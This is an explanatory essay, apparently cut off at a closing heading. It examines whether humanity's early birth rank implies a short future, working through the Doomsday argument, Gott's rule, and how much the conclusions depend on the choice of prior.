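# Inferring the chance of a long and good future from our early place in history

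## What is being inferred, and from what evidence?

Several philosophers and physicists have argued that we can infer something about humanity's future from our own place in its history. If humanity lasts for as long as the Earth can support it, or settles other stars, trillions of people will live after us and we are among the very first. If humanity dies out within the next few centuries, our place is unremarkable, because most of the people who ever live will have lived before us. Being among the very first can seem too great a coincidence, so some of these writers conclude that a vast future is less probable than it would otherwise appear. Others instead doubt that people alive today have more influence over the future than almost anyone else who will ever live.

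If humanity has a long future, our living so early in it would be a large coincidence. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which argues that effects on the far future should dominate our most important decisions, compares the 5,000 years of recorded history with the time that may remain. Humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammalian species. The Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, and stars will keep forming for trillions.

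### How many people have lived, and how many could follow

The arguments usually count people instead of years. A person's birth rank is her place in the order of all human births. The total population, N, is the number of people who have ever lived or ever will.

Nobody knows our birth rank exactly. The most widely repeated figure, about 117 billion births up to 2022, comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) uses about 60 billion, and a recalculation in Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) gives 66 billion, with a range of roughly 54 to 83 billion.

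Most of the gap between 117 and 66 billion comes from assumptions about how long people used to live. In a population that neither grows nor shrinks, the yearly birth rate equals one divided by life expectancy, so shorter lives mean more births. The Bureau's demographers assume a life expectancy of about 10 years for most of human history, or about 80 births a year for every 1,000 people. Random Lives assumes 24 years for farming populations, or about 42 births. The Bureau counts 55 billion births before 1 CE, while the figures in Random Lives come to only about 25 billion by 500 CE. Random Lives has better support for its life expectancy. Census papyri from Roman Egypt indicate 20 to 25 years, whereas the Bureau mentions only an uncited estimate for Iron Age France. However, Random Lives is a personal project, and its populations before 10,000 BCE come largely from an AI model's guesses,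 though that period contributes only about 3 billion births to the total.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. An older edition of the Population Reference Bureau article began 50,000 years ago and estimated 108 billion births; the current one begins in 190,000 BCE. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* identifies other sources of disagreement, such as whether "human" covers the whole genus *Homo* and whether 170 million or 300 million people were alive in 1 CE. The method of calculation matters as well. From one set of data, fitting growth curves between the known dates gives about 93 billion births, while simple averaging gives more than 140 billion.

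This uncertainty matters little for the arguments about our position, because it amounts to a factor of about two, while the possible futures differ by factors of billions. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) makes a deliberately low estimate for the Earth alone. It assumes that only one billion people live in each century, about a tenth of the present level, for the roughly one billion years that the planet remains habitable. Over those ten million centuries, ten thousand trillion people would live. If humanity then settled 0.1 percent of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, a trillion trillion people would be still to come. Greaves and MacAskill cite both smaller and larger scenarios. The table compares four of these futures with the 117 billion births so far.

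| Possible future | People still to come | Past births as a share of N |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, for about a million years (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^14 | about 1 in 860 |
| Earth, for about a billion years (MacAskill) | 10^16 | about 1 in 85,000 |
| 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's stars (MacAskill) | 10^24 | about 1 in 8.5 trillion |
| Civilisation across the Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^36 | about 1 in 8.5 trillion trillion |

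These figures are estimates of how many people could live if humanity survives and spreads, not forecasts. The dispute is about how likely humanity is to survive and spread.

### The claim that the present is decisive

Some of the arguments rely on a second claim about our position, that we live in an unusually dangerous and decisive period. Three writers have made influential versions of this claim.

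In a 1994 passage that MacAskill quotes, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a progression that might occur on many worlds. An intelligent species discovers science and soon acquires the means to destroy itself. Some civilisations limit what they may do and pass safely through what Sagan called the "time of perils", while others perish. Mogensen reports that in 1998 the philosopher John Leslie described the next century and a half as "a period of grave danger", and thought that if humanity got through it, it would have an excellent chance of surviving for many further millennia.

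The philosopher Derek Parfit also made the claim, in increasingly strong terms. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", and that if we act wisely humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, since only we could give rise to a civilisation lasting billions of years.

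All three expected the danger to fall once humanity had survived the present period. The claim depends on this, because a species that faced high risk in every century would be unlikely to have a vast future. If they are right, people alive now can change the chances of everything that follows. Mogensen notes that you and I would then be among the most important people who will ever live, which he says only a narcissist would believe without strong evidence.

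The two supposed facts are not equally well supported. Our birth rank is a rough count, while the claim that we live in a decisive period is a judgement about present technology and future safety. MacAskill notes that Parfit asserted this claim without argument in his written work. In the 2015 talk, Parfit did give one reason, which was that settlements on other planets would protect humanity against dangers such as a large asteroid.

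### How evidence changes a probability

We can work out what either fact supports using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities given evidence. A medical test is a convenient example.

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it comes out positive for everyone who has the disease and for 5 percent of healthy people. If a person we know nothing else about tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease?

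Before the test, the probability is 1 in 1,000. This is the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before we take a stated piece of evidence into account. We can also express it as odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false: here 1 to 999. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true. A positive result has a probability of 100 percent if she is ill and 5 percent if she is healthy. The ratio of those two likelihoods, 20, is the *Bayes factor*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out the general rule, which in terms of odds amounts to this:

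posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after we take the evidence into account. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 999 by 20 gives 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50, a probability of roughly 2 percent. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so about one in 51 people with a positive result has the disease.

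Many people, including doctors, find this surprising. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) describes a study in which physicians faced essentially this problem. Only 18 percent answered correctly, while 45 percent gave 95 percent as their answer. That answer accounts for the test's error rate but apparently ignores the base rate, which is how common the disease is in the relevant population. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

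The positive result is still good evidence, since it makes the disease about twenty times more probable than before. The disease remains improbable because it was so rare to begin with. If it affected 1 person in 10, a test with the same Bayes factor would turn prior odds of 1 to 9 into posterior odds of 20 to 9, a probability of about 69 percent. Two doctors who agree about the test could therefore disagree about how likely the patient is to have the disease, if they disagreed about how common it is. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. He argues that the base rate for such a claim is so low that the apparent evidence for it is almost certainly a false positive.

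### Treating oneself as a random sample

Trials can establish the likelihoods for a medical test, but nobody can run a trial on our place in history. The likelihoods in these arguments come instead from the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn, such as all human beings.

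MacAskill illustrates the idea with Scotland, which has about 5.4 million people. Before a Scot considers any evidence about how funny she is, she should put the probability that she is among the 100 funniest people in the country at 100 in 5.4 million. The Doomsday argument applies the same principle to birth rank, and it depends on the result that you are far more likely to find yourself among the first 117 billion people if N is small than if N is vast.

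Leslie devised a thought experiment to answer the objection that nobody drew us from an urn and that we could not have lived at any other time. Bostrom quotes it in an *FAQ* on the Doomsday argument. Experimenters plan to rear two batches of humans in different centuries, three people of one sex and five thousand of the other. You learn that you are one of these people and that you are female, but not which batch was to be female. Leslie holds that you should be almost certain it was the large one. If everyone in the experiment bet that they were in the large batch, five thousand would win and three would lose. If the two arrangements were equally probable beforehand, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives odds of 5,000 to 3 that the large batch is female.

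The case shows persuasively that it is sometimes reasonable to treat yourself as a random sample even when no one performed a draw. But it is easier than the case of humanity's future in one respect: the experiment contains 5,003 people whichever batch is female, whereas a short future and a vast future contain very different numbers of people. Some philosophers think this difference changes the answer, since they take your existence to be evidence for the larger number.

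### Survival, population and goodness

A "long and good future" is one in which humanity survives for a long time, a great many people live, and their lives go well. Any of these could happen without the others, but they are often not distinguished in discussions of our position in history.

The same total number of births can be spread over very different lengths of time, depending on the birth rate. About 135 million people were born in 2022, according to the Population Reference Bureau. At that rate, another 117 billion births would take less than nine centuries. At one million births a year, they would take 117,000 years. Both futures have the same N, and SSA gives our birth rank the same likelihood in each, although one lasts more than a hundred times longer. Greaves and MacAskill mention the conjecture that the human population might decline indefinitely after levelling off around 2100,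 because richer societies tend to have fewer children. Bostrom's *FAQ* notes that the argument from birth rank predicts doom soon only when combined with assumptions about future population figures.

Our birth rank is even more loosely connected to how good the future will be, since it would be the same whether later lives were happy or wretched. In the technical sense used in this debate, "doomsday" is the moment after which no more members of our reference class exist. If that class is narrow enough to exclude our successors, Bostrom observes, doomsday could happen because humans evolve into a much more advanced species, an outcome he and many others would welcome. Conversely, a trillion trillion people could live under conditions that nobody would choose.

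The arguments from our position therefore bear directly only on population. A conclusion about survival also requires an assumption about how many people will live in each century, and a conclusion about goodness requires a further assumption about what their lives will be like.

Even for population, a Bayes factor alone does not give a probability. The doctor can look up how common a disease is, but we have no comparable record of how often civilisations like ours survive and grow. We therefore need to ask how strongly, if at all, our position favours a short future over a vast one, and what we would have to know beforehand, about the risk of catastrophe in particular, to infer from that evidence how probable a vast future is.

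## How does an early position count against a large future, and how much of the result comes from the prior?

The Doomsday argument is the best-known attempt to measure how strongly our position favours a short future. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, according to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. John Leslie set it out clearly in print in 1989 and became its main defender, so many writers call it the Carter-Leslie argument. Leslie reasoned that, without evidence to the contrary, we should prefer to think our position in history is ordinary, as it would be if humanity were about to die out. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) turns this preference into a calculation.

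### From a birth rank to a Bayes factor

Number all the people who will ever live in order of birth, from 1 to N. Each person has a different rank, and under SSA you reason as if you were a random one of them, so you are equally likely to have any of the N ranks. The likelihood of one particular rank, r, is therefore:

P(r | N) = 1/N if N is at least r, and 0 if N is less than r

The likelihood is zero if N is smaller than your rank, since nobody can be the 60 billionth person in a history of only 50 billion people. Otherwise it depends only on N. If twice as many people will ever live, you are half as likely to have your rank.

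Mogensen compares two possible totals, 100 billion and 100 trillion people, and takes our birth rank to be 60 billion. The likelihood of that rank is 1 in 100 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 100 trillion on the larger. The ratio of these likelihoods is a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of the smaller total. The example depends on Mogensen's low count of past births, because the Population Reference Bureau's count of 117 billion would rule out the smaller total. Bostrom uses 200 billion and 200 trillion, which fit either count and give the same Bayes factor.

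Bostrom compares the reasoning to drawing from an urn. One urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million. A man picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one. The Bayes factor is 100,000, so he should be 99.999 percent sure that he drew from the small urn.

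In the Doomsday argument, our rank favours the smaller total because it is possible on both totals but more probable on the smaller one. Lacki (2021) points out in *The Noonday Argument* that a larger population contains more ranks you could have had, which makes each of them less probable. Rank 5 or rank 99 billion would have given the same Bayes factor of 1,000 as our actual rank. The calculation therefore does not measure how strange it would be to live near the beginning of history, although people often present the argument that way. A rank of 101 billion would have ruled out the smaller total.

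### One Bayes factor, three conclusions

Suppose our prior is 5 percent that 100 billion people will ever live and 95 percent that 100 trillion will. Imagine 100 possible histories, 5 with the smaller total and 95 with the larger, and pick one person at random from each. All 5 people from the small histories will be among the first 100 billion humans. The first 100 billion make up a thousandth of each large history, so on average 0.095 of the 95 people from large histories will be among them. About 98 percent of the people with such early ranks therefore come from small histories.

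A prior of 5 percent is an illustration, which both Mogensen and Bostrom use. The table repeats the calculation with two others.

| Prior for a total of 100 billion | Prior odds | Bayes factor | Posterior odds | Posterior for a total of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 19 | about 98% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 999 | about 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 999,999 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 999,999 | about 0.1% |

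Three people could accept every step of the argument and agree about their birth rank, yet one could end up nearly certain of a short future, another undecided, and the third nearly certain of a long one. They would differ only in how probable they thought a short future was to begin with.

The prior should reflect everything we know about humanity's prospects apart from our birth rank. Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), gives two examples of what it might include, the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth and the chance that a species which evolved to be competitive will destroy itself once it has the technology. Someone who has already lowered her probability of a vast future because it would make her so early must undo that adjustment before updating on her birth rank, or she will count the same evidence twice.

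This is awkward, because nobody estimates humanity's prospects before learning roughly when they were born. Bostrom suggests asking what you would have believed if you hadn't known your position. He offers this only as a way to see more clearly how strongly one fact supports another, not as a general theory of evidence. The man at the urn should not stick to even odds just because he looked at the ball before thinking about the probabilities.

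The Bayes factor also depends on which futures we compare, because it equals the larger total number of people divided by the smaller. If we compare 100 billion people with the trillion trillion who might live around 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's stars, the factor is ten trillion. If the larger future is instead a civilisation of 10^36 people across the whole galaxy, it is 10^25. A low enough prior for the short future can always outweigh the Bayes factor. But to go on thinking the galaxy-wide civilisation more likely than not, you would need to have given the short future a prior below about 1 in 10^25, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify so much confidence.

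Writers who agree on the likelihood describe its strength very differently. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive the same factor of 1/N and conclude that it "mildly downweights" very high totals. Lacki considers it far stronger than the evidence from normal scientific observation. Both descriptions are fair. Doubling the total only halves the likelihood, but there are about 83 doublings between 100 billion and 10^36.

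Lacki thinks that this strength counts against the argument. Suppose we apply the same reasoning to all intelligent beings, and astronomers announce that they have found a civilisation spanning a galaxy. Even if we had put the chance of a hoax at only one in a billion, the Bayes factor against so many observers would force us to conclude that the astronomers had faked their data. Brewer and colleagues partly defend the argument by noting that any statistical method will mislead someone who receives unusual data, which does not refute the method as long as such data are improbable. That would explain how sound reasoning could mislead the first people in a vast history, but it does not make it more sensible to reject direct observation because of a birth rank.

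Brewer and colleagues also describe a case in which the prior should dominate. After a worldwide calamity, a woman learns that she is the last human alive. Her rank is 1 if we count backwards from the end, and the same reasoning would favour a small past population. But she would know far more about how many people had lived than we know about how many will live, so the factor of 1/N would change her beliefs much less.

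### Many possible totals

The arithmetic is easy with only two hypotheses, but N could take an enormous number of values, so we need a prior that covers them all. A convenient family of priors makes the probability of each total proportional to N^(-a), where a is a positive number. The prior falls faster with N when a is larger. With a = 1, a total ten times as large is a tenth as probable, and with a = 2 it is a hundredth as probable.

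To take our birth rank into account, we multiply this prior by the likelihood, 1/N. The posterior is then proportional to N^(-a-1) for every N of at least r, and zero below that. We want the probability that N is more than k times our rank, for instance more than 1,000 times. Treating N as continuous, we divide the area under the posterior curve above kr by the area above r:

P(N > kr | r) = (kr)^(-a) / r^(-a) = k^(-a)

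The rank r cancels, so this probability is the same whether r is 60 billion or 117 billion. Setting the formula equal to 5 percent gives the total that N has a 95 percent chance of staying below.

| a | Posterior probability that N exceeds 1,000 times r | N is 95% likely to be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 50% | about 10 trillion times r |
| 1 | 0.1% | 20 times r |
| 2 | 1 in a million | about 4.5 times r |

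The likelihood is the same in every row, but the chance of a future a thousand times as populous as the past ranges from one in two to one in a million.

The top row assumes a prior that strongly favors a vast future, so it isn't the result for a cautious or neutral person. When a is 1 or less, the prior probabilities add up to a finite total only if we set a maximum for N. Suppose that the maximum is 10^36 people and our rank is 60 billion. With a = 0.1, the prior probability that N is less than 1,000 times our rank is about 1 in 10^20. The posterior probability that N exceeds that level is as high as 50 percent mostly because the prior was almost certain of it. With a = 1 and the same maximum, the prior gives about an 88 percent chance that N exceeds 1,000 times our rank, and learning our rank reduces this to 0.1 percent. With a = 2, the prior chance of a total that large is about 1 in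 1,000, and the factor of 1/N makes it about 1,000 times smaller again, so the prior accounts for half of the pessimism in the bottom row.

Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, uses this family of priors to argue that an ignorant person should make no prediction about N. He restricts a to values above 1, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and states that the 95 percent limit grows without bound as a approaches 1. This does not follow from his formula, in which the limit is 20^(1/a) times r. That limit approaches 20 times r as a approaches 1 and grows without bound only as a approaches zero. His conclusion could still hold if an ignorant person also had to consider other priors. For example, a flat prior that gives every total up to 10^36 the same probability leaves about an 88 percent chance that N exceeds 1,000 times our rank, and raising the maximum raises that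 chance.

None of these priors covers a human race that never ends. If N were infinite, we could not give every rank the same positive probability, because the probabilities would add up to more than one. If we gave every rank a probability of zero, our own rank would count as impossible. In *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, Eastmond considers this a serious gap, since an unending human race is at least logically possible. The usual calculation assumes that N is finite.

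### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion independently, and apparently without using a prior. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he had not timed his visit to see the Wall go up or come down, so he assumed it fell at a random moment in the Wall's existence. That gave him a 50 percent chance of seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future is three times as long as its past, and at the end it is a third as long. He therefore predicted, with 50 percent confidence, that the Wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

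Gott published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), this time with 95 percent confidence. If the present is a random moment, there is a 95 percent chance that between 2.5 and 97.5 percent of the whole duration has passed. If 2.5 percent has passed, 97.5 percent remains, which is 39 times as much. If 97.5 percent has passed, the remainder is 1/39 of the past. For a species about 200,000 years old, Gott obtained a future of between 5,100 and 7.8 million years. In general, his rule gives:

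P(future is at least Y times the past) = 1/(1 + Y)

Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals that were running in New York on the day the *Nature* paper appeared. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within the predicted interval. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the top of the interval is more than 1,500 times the bottom. A play that had been running for a year would have fit the prediction if it closed at any time between nine days and 39 years later.

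Gott's interval is also only one of many we could construct. Lacki imagines a teacher who thinks that the special place to avoid is the centre of history. By the same reasoning, she is 95 percent confident that the number of people still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion, a narrow band around the number already born. Her interval is as valid as Gott's, and it is compatible with an endless future. Lacki notes that the Carter-Leslie version does not have this problem, because its factor of 1/N directly lowers the probability of large totals, and choosing a different interval only hides that effect.

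A more serious difficulty is that Gott's rule ignores what we know about the thing in question. It would give a 60-year-old an even chance of living to 120, for example. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains why the rule still looks so plausible. In a large group of things that began at random times and are still going on, half will be in the first half of their existence, whatever their usual lifespans, so the rule is true of the group. But once we know the age of one member, the right comparison is only with others of the same age, and how long those last depends on how long such things usually last.

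Caves offered Gott a bet to make the point. In 1999 he compiled a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. Six were more than ten years old. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age. Gott declined, saying he did not make bets. He also argued that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. All six dogs had died by 2008, before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

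Gott himself wrote that his rule is most useful when we have no data on how long similar things last, as with the human race, and that we can better predict a person's lifespan from statistics on people who have died. We have no record of other civilisations, but Bostrom objects that we still know a good deal that bears on how long humanity will last. His comparison is with someone plotting to blow up Stonehenge tonight, who would not predict its future from its age.

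Rebuilding Gott's rule as a Bayesian argument shows what it assumes. P. Buch did this in a 1994 comment in *Nature*, using a prior for the total duration T proportional to 1/T, and Gott endorsed the result. For births, the equivalent is a prior proportional to 1/N, which is the case a = 1 in the table above. The chance that N exceeds k times our rank is then 1/k. Gott's rule gives the same answer with Y = k − 1, because if N is k times the past, the future is k − 1 times the past. On this basis, Eastmond calculates a 90 percent probability that fewer than ten times as many people will ever live as have lived so far. He notes that Leslie leaves the prior open, while Gott fixes it. Gott's precise figures come from that choice, and it is controversial whether ignorance justifies it.

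Gott's most striking claim depends heavily on this choice. He estimates that we have about a one in a billion chance of colonising the galaxy, because doing so would increase our numbers about a billionfold. With k equal to a billion, the formula gives that same chance if a = 1, but about 13 percent for the same birth rank if a = 0.1.

Caves rejects Buch's reconstruction too. If you arrive at a random time, your chance of finding something in progress is proportional to its total duration, T. This favours long durations by a factor of T, which exactly cancels the factor of 1/T from learning the thing's age. The observation then only rules out durations shorter than the observed age. On this view, Gott's predictions would require a prior proportional to 1/T^2, which already gives very long durations much less weight.

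That seems right for the Berlin Wall, since Gott could have visited Berlin before the Wall went up or after it came down. It is less clear for humanity, because no human could have existed before humanity began or after it ended. Bostrom calls the relevant condition the "no-outsider requirement". Some philosophers argue that our existence supplies the missing factor anyway and cancels the shift. Kopf, Krtouš and Page took this position in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994).

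### Years or births

Gott's interval for our species uses years, while the Carter-Leslie argument uses births. The two methods give very different answers because the human population has grown enormously. The table applies the rule to years and to births, and converts the results at the 2022 rate of about 135 million births a year.

| What we count | Past | 95% interval for the future | Converted at 135 million births a year |
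|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 690 billion to 1,050 trillion births |
| Births | 60 billion births | 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion births | 11 to 17,000 years |

If we measure our place in history in years, humanity has a 97.5 percent chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years. The chance falls to about 8 percent if we count births instead and assume a constant birth rate.

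SSA supports counting births because it treats you as a random *person*, and a random person is more likely to live at some times than at others. By the Population Reference Bureau's figures, more than half of all births so far have been since 1 CE, in about the last 1 percent of our species' existence. Gott himself wrote that you are likely to live in a high-population century because most people are born in such centuries. This is a good reason not to treat the present as a random moment in the life of the species.

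If we count births, however, we need to forecast future birth rates to say when humanity will end. In Bostrom's example, the population levels out at 12 billion and people live for about 80 years. Gott's rule then gives a 75 percent chance that humanity will end within 1,200 years.

The result also depends on whose births we count. We could count the whole genus *Homo*, which includes earlier species such as *Homo erectus*, instead of *Homo sapiens* alone. Our birth rank is higher in the larger group, so the predicted total is higher too. Brewer and colleagues show that the two calculations don't contradict each other, because one predicts the total for the genus and the other predicts the total for our species.

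### From a smaller population to a risk of extinction

Assume SSA, and set aside any evidence from our existence itself. If one total is k times another and both are at least our birth rank, r, then learning r shifts the odds towards the smaller total by a factor of k. Leslie stressed that this shift does not prove that doom will come soon. Someone who was extremely confident in a long future could still be fairly confident after taking the argument into account.

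The shift is also much smaller when comparing two short futures than when comparing a short future with a vast one. At 135 million births a year, and again counting 60 billion births so far, about 73.5 billion people will ever have lived if humanity ends in a century, and 195 billion if it ends in a thousand years. The Bayes factor between the two is only about 2.7. Our birth rank is therefore weak evidence about whether humanity will last for one century or ten, even though it is strong evidence against a total of 100 trillion people.

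Adding a third hypothesis to the earlier example shows how this affects the risk of extinction. The priors, which are invented, still give a short future a total probability of 5 percent, but divide it between two dates.

| Hypothesis | N | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends in 100 years | 73.5 billion | 1% | about 39% |
| Humanity ends in 1,000 years | 195 billion | 4% | about 58% |
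| Vast future | 100 trillion | 95% | about 3% |

The probability that humanity will have a short future rises to about 97 percent, but the probability that it will end within a century is 39 percent. That second figure is still high, mainly because the vast future has lost nearly all of its probability to the two short futures. If we divide the priors of both short futures by 1,000 and give the rest to the vast future, the posterior for extinction within a century falls to about 1.3 percent. Our birth rank alone therefore doesn't determine the risk of extinction, which also depends on how we divide the prior among all the possible futures.

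Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) puts the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2 percent a year over the coming century, or about 18 percent in total, using a version of the argument that he says is immune to the objection from our existence. Gott's rule for births gives almost the same figure. At the present birth rate, another 13.5 billion people will be born in the next century, or 22.5 percent of the 60 billion born so far, and the rule gives an 18 percent chance that fewer than 13.5 billion remain to be born. With 117 billion past births, the chance would be about 10 percent. This calculation requires a prior proportional to 1/N, a forecast of the birth rate and a count of everyone who has ever lived, so it is misleading to treat its result as following from our place in history alone.

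Leslie did not think any such probability was fixed in advance. He hoped that people who accepted the argument would work harder to reduce the dangers, for instance through nuclear disarmament or watching for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. If they succeeded, the prior for a short future would be lower, and so would the posterior, given the same birth rank.

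## Can the prior be fixed without evidence about catastrophe?

Leslie claimed only that our birth rank should shift whatever estimate of the risk we already have, as Sober notes in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*. Bostrom agrees in his *FAQ* and adds that the shift occurs whatever your prior is. The one exception is a person who is already certain how many humans will ever live, because no evidence can change her estimate.

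Bostrom writes in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (2002), another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, that the only legitimate source for the prior is an empirical assessment of the threats to human survival, including a guess about dangers that nobody has yet imagined. Someone who accepts the Doomsday argument should therefore start from the same prior as someone who rejects it.

Critics answer that a shift in probability doesn't yield a forecast when the starting probability is unknown. Sober gives the example of noises in his attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, the noises would be certain, so the gremlin hypothesis has the highest possible likelihood, yet few of us would think it probable. A short future could likewise remain improbable even though our birth rank favours it.

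The two sides agree on this, but they disagree about how interesting the argument is if someone must first estimate the risk of catastrophe by ordinary means. It would be far more interesting if we could start from complete ignorance and infer the risk from our birth rank alone.

### Starting from ignorance

Suppose we know only that N lies between 100 billion and a million billion (10^15). How probable is it that N is above 10 trillion (10^13)? According to the *principle of indifference*, we should give equal probabilities to possibilities that we have no reason to distinguish. To apply it, we have to decide what the possibilities are.

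If we give every total N from 10^11 to 10^15 the same probability, the chance that N is above 10 trillion is 99 percent, because 99 percent of the totals in that range are. If we instead give every order of magnitude the same probability, by spreading it evenly over log N, the chance is 50 percent, because two of the four tenfold steps in the range are above 10 trillion. Spreading the probability evenly over the square root of N gives 91 percent.

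We can now take our birth rank into account by multiplying each prior by 1/N, as the self-sampling assumption (SSA) requires.

| Indifferent over | Prior probability that N exceeds 10 trillion | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| N | 99% | 50% |
| Square root of N | 91% | 9% |
| log N | 50% | 1% |

In all three rows, the odds that N exceeds 10 trillion fall by a factor of exactly 100. They fall from 100:1 to 1:1 in the first row, and from 1:1 to 1:100 in the last. The conclusions differ only because each row's prior expresses ignorance on a different scale.

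The physician and statistician Steven Goodman objected to Gott's rule on these grounds in a 1994 comment in *Nature*. According to Sober, Goodman argued that someone who has no idea how many years a thing will last also has no idea about the roots or powers of that number, and that indifference over each of them gives a different answer. Gott replied that some versions of the principle are valid, including his own, which says that we should not regard our position as special. But this does not imply that we are equally likely to be anywhere.

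Being indifferent about when humanity will end, rather than about the total number of births, gives different answers again, depending on future birth rates. The unit of time makes no difference. If the birth rate stays constant, indifference about the year of extinction is the same as indifference over N, and the prior is 99 percent. If the total number of births instead grows tenfold every thousand years, humanity would take 4,000 years to go from 100 billion births to a million billion. It would spend the second half of that time above 10 trillion, so the prior is 50 percent. Choosing between these would require a forecast of birth rates, and then we would no longer be reasoning from ignorance.

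The upper limit of a million billion was also arbitrary. Raising it to 10^36 increases the posterior in the first row from 50 to 92 percent but leaves the posterior for log N at 1 percent.

Removing the limit altogether creates another problem, because if infinitely many totals each have the same positive probability, those probabilities add up to infinity instead of one. A prior proportional to 1/N, which expresses indifference over log N, has the same defect, since each tenfold step adds the same amount to the sum and the steps never end. Statisticians call such priors *improper*. Benétreau-Dupin notes that they usually accept one if updating on the evidence produces a posterior that adds up to one. The 1/N prior meets this condition because its posterior is proportional to 1/N^2, and Buch's version of Gott's rule relies on this. The flat prior's posterior is proportional to 1/N, which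 is still improper.

Bostrom thinks that a flat prior represents ignorance poorly anyway. It would make a total of between 100 and 500 billion humans no more probable than a total in an equally wide range above 10^20, which he finds highly implausible. It would also be absurdly reassuring. He remarks that anyone who feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis could have become as confident of survival as she liked just by considering more and more possible totals.

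### Can one observation tell us anything?

Some critics argue that our birth rank carries no information about the future. In *Doomsday*, Lampton (2019) compares two ranges for the total number of humans who will ever live, 10^11 to 10^12 and 10^17 to 10^18. He gives every total the same prior and adds up the likelihoods, 1/N, within each range, which gives 2.303 for both. He infers that we cannot use one observation to distinguish a quick doom from a distant one, and that anyone who gets a different result is only recovering the assumptions in their prior.

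Adding the values of 1/N is a mistake, because the sum, 2.303, is greater than 1 and so cannot be a probability. The probability of our birth rank, given that N lies somewhere in a group, is the average of 1/N across the group, which is a million times smaller for the group with larger totals. Lampton considers averaging and rejects it, on the grounds that each additional total is another way we could have obtained our rank. That is true, but each additional total has only a share of the group's prior probability.

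Lampton's own examples show the shift he denies. With a flat prior, the group of larger totals starts out a million times more probable because it contains a million times as many possibilities. Our birth rank then makes the two groups equally probable. With a prior of 1/N, the groups start out equally probable, and the smaller totals end up a million times more probable. This second result comes entirely from the birth rank, though Lampton thinks the prior produced it. He is right that someone with a flat prior and no upper limit on N could not predict a maximum, but that is a reason to doubt the prior.

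Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver made a more careful objection in 1998, which Bostrom quotes and answers. They called a sample of one "catastrophically" small and argued that the prior would dominate the result unless we artificially limited the hypotheses. In their example, every total from 1 billion to 2,048 billion humans, in steps of 1 billion, is equally probable at first. Updating on being the 60 billionth human then gives an expected total of 562 billion, which does not suggest imminent doom, and a wider range would make it larger.

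Bostrom points out that the expected total has still fallen a long way. The fall is 47 percent, from 1,054 billion. He puts it at 43 percent because he starts from 994 billion, which before the update was the expected number of people yet to be born, not the expected total. The correction makes his reply slightly stronger. Korb and Oliver are nevertheless right that the prior largely determines the final figure. A single observation can be strong evidence against very large totals but leave the size of N very uncertain.

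Korb and Oliver also tested how often the argument leads to correct guesses. If a population dies out after 1,000 members, and each member guesses that the total will be no more than twice her own rank, 501 of them are right and 499 are wrong. Korb and Oliver considered this little better than tossing a coin. Bostrom answers that they chose the boldest guess that someone using the argument would accept at even odds, so she should expect to be right only about half the time. If the members had guessed "no more than three times my rank", 667 would have been right, and if they had guessed "no more than thirty times my rank", 967 would have been.

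This is a fair reply, but as with Gott's rule, a high success rate across the whole group does not apply to a member whose rank we know. The rule fails for the 499 people with the lowest ranks. Whether we are in their position depends on how large N is, which is what we wanted to find out.

### Using a set of priors

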